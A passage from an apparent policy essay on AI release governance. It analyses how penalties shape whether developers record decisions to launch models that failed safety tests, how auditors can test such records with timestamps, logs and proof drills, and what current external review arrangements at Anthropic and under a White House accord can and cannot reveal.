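Viscusi's main proposal does cover deliberate choices. If a company analysed a risk by the federal government's methods, using the government's value for a life saved ($9.1 million at the time), plaintiffs could not introduce the analysis as evidence, but the company could still use it in its defence. The company would lose this protection if the analysis favoured a safety measure that it then left out. An AI version might protect a complete entry written before launch, unless the entry's reasons favoured delay. But AI developers have no agreed method for estimating these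 risks, so courts would struggle to tell a sound analysis from one that the company wrote to justify its launch date.

### When silence is cheaper

Penalties can also change what a company writes. Suppose a company has knowingly launched a model that missed a criterion, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a regulator will investigate. As in the earlier example, the fine is €10 million for a knowing breach and €2 million for a negligent one, and without a record the regulator has a one-in-five chance of proving that the company knew. A record is worth €200,000 to the company because staff can learn from it.

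With a record, the company expects to lose €800,000, which is 10 per cent of €10 million (€1 million) minus the €200,000. Without one, the average fine is €3.6 million, so it expects to lose 10 per cent of that, or €360,000. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Expected cost with a record | Expected cost without one | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
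| None | €800,000 | €360,000 | Silence |
| Chance of an investigation doubles to 20% | €1.8 million | €720,000 | Silence |
| Regulator can prove unwritten knowledge four times in five | €800,000 | €840,000 | Record |
| Fine for a recorded acceptance falls to €5 million | €300,000 | €360,000 | Record |
| Extra €5 million penalty for a missing record | €800,000 | €860,000 | Record |

More investigations alone make it more attractive to leave acceptances unrecorded, because a regulator who opens a case will find any written ones. Investigations encourage record-keeping only if the regulator can also uncover unrecorded acceptances, for example from access logs and testimony. Otherwise the regulator needs to change the penalties. With a 10 per cent chance of investigation, the extra penalty for a missing record has to exceed €4.4 million.

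A company that expects to fail could pay even less by skipping the test. If the regulator could then prove only negligence, the expected cost would be €200,000. Even if a criterion with no result counted as missed, as suggested earlier, skipping the test would cost less than failing it and recording the failure, unless the extra penalty for a missing record also applied and exceeded €6 million.

Real penalties can be far too small to have this effect. General Motors estimated in 2007 that recalling the cars with the faulty switch would cost $100 million. The regulator could fine it at most $35 million for failing to report the defect, so the fine would have been smaller than the cost of the recall even if discovery had been certain. Viscusi calculates that a suitable penalty would have been $118 million, or $9.1 million for each of the 13 deaths. Comparing the fine with the estimated recall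 cost leaves out lawsuits and lost sales, and GM's recalls eventually cost about $4.1 billion.

### Acceptance as a licence

Making written acceptances too safe for the people who sign them creates the opposite problem. If signing an exception reliably reduces the penalty, executives may come to see the form as just something they must complete to launch. NASA's waivers before the Challenger disaster show that a documented acceptance can be repeated until it seems routine.

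The example shows why a discount is riskier than a penalty for silence. Both give the company a reason to put its acceptance in writing, but the discount also makes launching cheaper than it was before the reform. The cheapest way to launch costs €300,000 with the discount and €800,000 with the extra penalty. If waiting for a retest would cost €500,000, the company would launch under the discount and wait under the penalty.

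Heavier penalties for missing records therefore seem the better choice, provided they don't punish companies for honest mistakes. A company that overlooked a bad result could avoid the extra penalty by producing the nil return it filed at launch. A company that knowingly filed a false return should pay more than one that filed nothing. The extra penalty would also have to cover entries too vague to identify the missed criterion, or companies could avoid it by writing "risks reviewed". If a regulator still wanted to offer a discount, it could limit the discount to the first exception for each criterion and withdraw it once the exception expired.

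## How outsiders can test a decision record

Penalizing missing or false records works only if someone can detect them. To do that, an auditor has to compare the records with evidence that their author didn't control, such as test results, access logs and other people's messages.

### Tests for a misleading record

The simplest deception is to write an entry in October and date it 9 March. A *trusted timestamp* would expose this. The company's software computes a *hash* of the entry, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and sends it to an outside service. The service adds the time and digitally signs the hash and time together. It receives only the hash, so the entry stays confidential. Anyone with the entry can later recompute the hash and confirm that this exact text existed by that time.

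A timestamp can't prove that the company wrote only one version. The company could timestamp both an approval and a refusal on the same day and later produce whichever suited it. An *append-only log* makes this harder, because each entry includes the hash of the one before, and removing or changing an old entry breaks the chain. The company could still rebuild the whole chain in secret, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider every week. These methods can reveal that an entry was changed or removed, but not whether it was true.

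An entry written before the release can still give reasons that someone found after making the decision. To test for this, an auditor can compare the entry with drafts and messages. If the entry cites a new filter, but the chief safety officer approved the launch at 2 pm and first heard about the filter at 4 pm, the filter wasn't the reason for the approval, though it may still be a good reason to launch. If a customer contract appears in an early draft but not in the final version, the auditor should ask who took it out. The change may be innocent, because people often work out their reasons as they write. The comparison matters most when a company has compiled its account after a regulator asked for it, as the EU Code permits.

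To find missing entries, an auditor needs to start with the test results rather than the log, list every miss and look for an entry for each. Financial auditors check for unrecorded debts the same way, starting with the bills and looking for each one in the accounts. The test results may be incomplete too, so the auditor should compare them with the policy's list of criteria and with the testing system's own history. If that history shows 31 test runs and the company has 28 reports, three tests may have crashed, or someone may have withheld reports because the results were bad.

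Boilerplate such as "risks reviewed, mitigations adequate" would fit any miss. An outsider can quickly test for it by covering the names of the criteria in a batch of entries and seeing whether a reader can match each entry to its test report. Checking what the company did after launch reveals more. The jailbreak entry proposed earlier expired on 8 May and covered 500 customers. An auditor could find out whether the company had retested the model or renewed the exception by then, how many customers were using the model on 9 May, and whether anyone reopened the decision after a jailbreak got past the filter. If the company did not act on the expiry date and conditions, it may have included them only for appearance, although staff might have meant them and then forgotten.

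The person who signed may never have seen the evidence. To check, the auditor should interview them before showing them the entry, and ask which criterion the model missed, by how much, and what result would have made them refuse. The interview works best within a few weeks of the launch, because a vague answer a year later may only reflect a poor memory. A lawyer can also coach someone who never opened the report, so the auditor should check the access log too, although opening the report doesn't prove that the person understood it.

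### An audit of twelve missed criteria

Suppose an auditor examines a company that released four models last year and tested each against 24 criteria. The 96 results include 12 misses. The log has entries for 9 of them, 7 of them written before the release they concern. If the auditor had started with the log, they would have found 9 entries, each matching a real miss, and might have praised the company's record-keeping without noticing that 3 entries were missing.

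The seven early entries pass the timing test but still have to pass the other tests. For the remaining five misses, the auditor can conclude that the log contained no acceptance when the company released the model. If company policy requires an entry before release, the company broke that policy five times.

The two late entries also show that somebody knew about each miss by the date of the entry. If the accepting authority signed them, the company accepted the risk of continued use from then on. But they don't establish what anyone knew at launch, since even the words "approved by phone before release" are only a later claim. For the three misses with no entry, the auditor can't tell whether anyone in charge ever learned of them. The auditor would therefore be wrong to report all five misses as oversights or all five as hidden acceptances.

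Other evidence may settle some of these cases.

| Miss | Entry | What else the auditor finds | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four days after release | Two days before launch, the chief safety officer opened the report and wrote "fine if the filter is on" | Accepted before release, recorded late |
| B | Six weeks after release | No manager opened the report until the day before the entry | Overlooked at launch, accepted later |
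| C | None | The launch dashboard showed the previous model's result, and nobody opened the new report | Overlooked |
| D | None | A product manager told a tester that the result was "close enough" | Accepted without authority |
| E | None | Two managers opened the report before launch, and neither remembers it | Unknown |

For miss A, the auditor should also check that the filter was on. Miss E should stay "unknown" in the audit report, even though the company will want a more definite answer, because a guess would lead to the wrong remedy about as often as the right one.

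### Proof drills

A full audit takes weeks. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a smaller exercise called a *proof drill*. A team from several departments has a set time to reconstruct one recent case from existing records, well enough for an independent reviewer to follow it from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work and adjusting for risk.

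The file needs four things:

- a timestamped trail of what went into the system, what came out, what people changed and what action followed;
- the version of the system in use at the time, with its instructions, main settings and approvals for important changes;
- the main information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from;
- the person responsible, the checks they made, and the reasons for any important changes afterwards.

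Bouzoukas's method is meant for everyday decisions, such as an AI tool ranking a safety complaint as low priority, but it should also suit releases. An examiner would pick one missed criterion and ask for the test report, the model version, the entry in the decision record, the evidence behind it and a record of what happened when the exception expired. If the company can't produce the file in time, Bouzoukas would treat that as a weakness to fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing.

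The 72-hour deadline leaves a company less time to invent a history, but still ample time to write one false page. The examiner should therefore accept explanations written after the request only as a guide to older documents. The examiner should also choose the case from the test results, because a company that picked its own case could pass every time.

One drill can easily fail to reveal a missing entry. In the invented audit, 3 of the 12 misses had no entry, so a drill on one miss chosen at random would have a 25 per cent chance of finding a gap. Four drills on different misses would still have about a 25 per cent chance of finding none of the three. Bouzoukas bases the idea on cybersecurity, where organisations rehearse their response to an attack, and cites no trial of proof drills themselves, though they would be inexpensive to try.

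### Who can run these tests now

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the review, and as of early December 2026 Anthropic does not appear to have published one.

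An outside reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and sent them to the board with the internal criticism. But release approvals don't have to be in writing, so the company could pass the review without showing why it approved a particular launch.

Anthropic's employees may be better placed to spot a false account. Some receive the unredacted Risk Reports, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. A tester could notice that a report gives the wrong figure, and an engineer could notice that it describes a filter as active when it was off that month. Either could then use the company's channel for reporting noncompliance. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect them from retaliation, and the policy bars non-disparagement terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But employees can report only what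 they know, and few would know what two executives said on a phone call.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to have outsiders assess their internal controls when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company's controls should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work, and a board committee should receive the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

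In December, the companies agreed to deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could start work before there is a standard to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

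An auditor assessing whether controls worked could reasonably ask why a model had launched after failing a test, but the published commitments don't specifically require this question. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope that leaves out its biggest risks. These gaps are real, though Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules.

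Anthropic has gone further than the accord by letting evaluators work inside the company. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to speak to staff, check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and "follow the decisions that govern how those models are built and deployed". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving similar access and would publish its risk assessments.

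This access could make most of the tests above possible. An embedded evaluator could read an entry before launch, ask the signatory about it the same day, and keep a dated copy that the company couldn't later rewrite. It is unclear whether evaluators will do this, because no standards yet exist for what they may see or how they should report it. Anthropic also pays Accenture, although it considers pooled or government funding better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

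Evaluators with good access may still be unable to publish what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. An auditor of release decisions would need the same right, because readers otherwise couldn't tell a weak case from a strong one whose evidence had been removed.

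### What a check of procedure can't show

Suppose an auditor finds that the jailbreak entry passes every test. The timestamp is from 9 March, the messages match the stated reasons, the chief safety officer remembers the figure of 9 in 1,000, and the company retested the model before the exception expired. The auditor has good evidence that the company knowingly accepted the risk, but the tests don't show whether it should have.

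The filter had stopped 46 of 50 new variants, and the head of testing thought the trial was too small. Deciding who was right means judging how many of the 500 customers might attempt an attack, how much harm a successful attack could do, and what the consequences of a two-week delay would have been. An auditor trained to check signatures and dates may have no view on these questions.

Procedural results can even be misleading about safety. A company that accepts 12 serious risks and documents each one perfectly would pass, but it could easily be more dangerous than a company that fails because it didn't record one trivial miss.

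To test the judgement itself, a company could give several outside experts the evidence that the chief safety officer had on 9 March, without telling them what happened afterwards, and ask whether they would have approved the launch. If four out of five would have refused, the company should worry even if nothing went wrong. Hiding the outcome keeps the experts from judging the officer with hindsight, but they might overlook the same risks as the rest of the industry.

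Anthropic's policy has a separate process that comes closer to this than the annual procedural review. When external reviewers examine a Risk Report, Anthropic asks them to assess how strong its reasoning is, identify key claims they disagree with, and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They receive a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They could therefore say that a risk was too high to accept, which the procedural reviewer isn't asked to do. But a Risk Report isn't about a single launch, so they might never see the evidence behind a particular launch.
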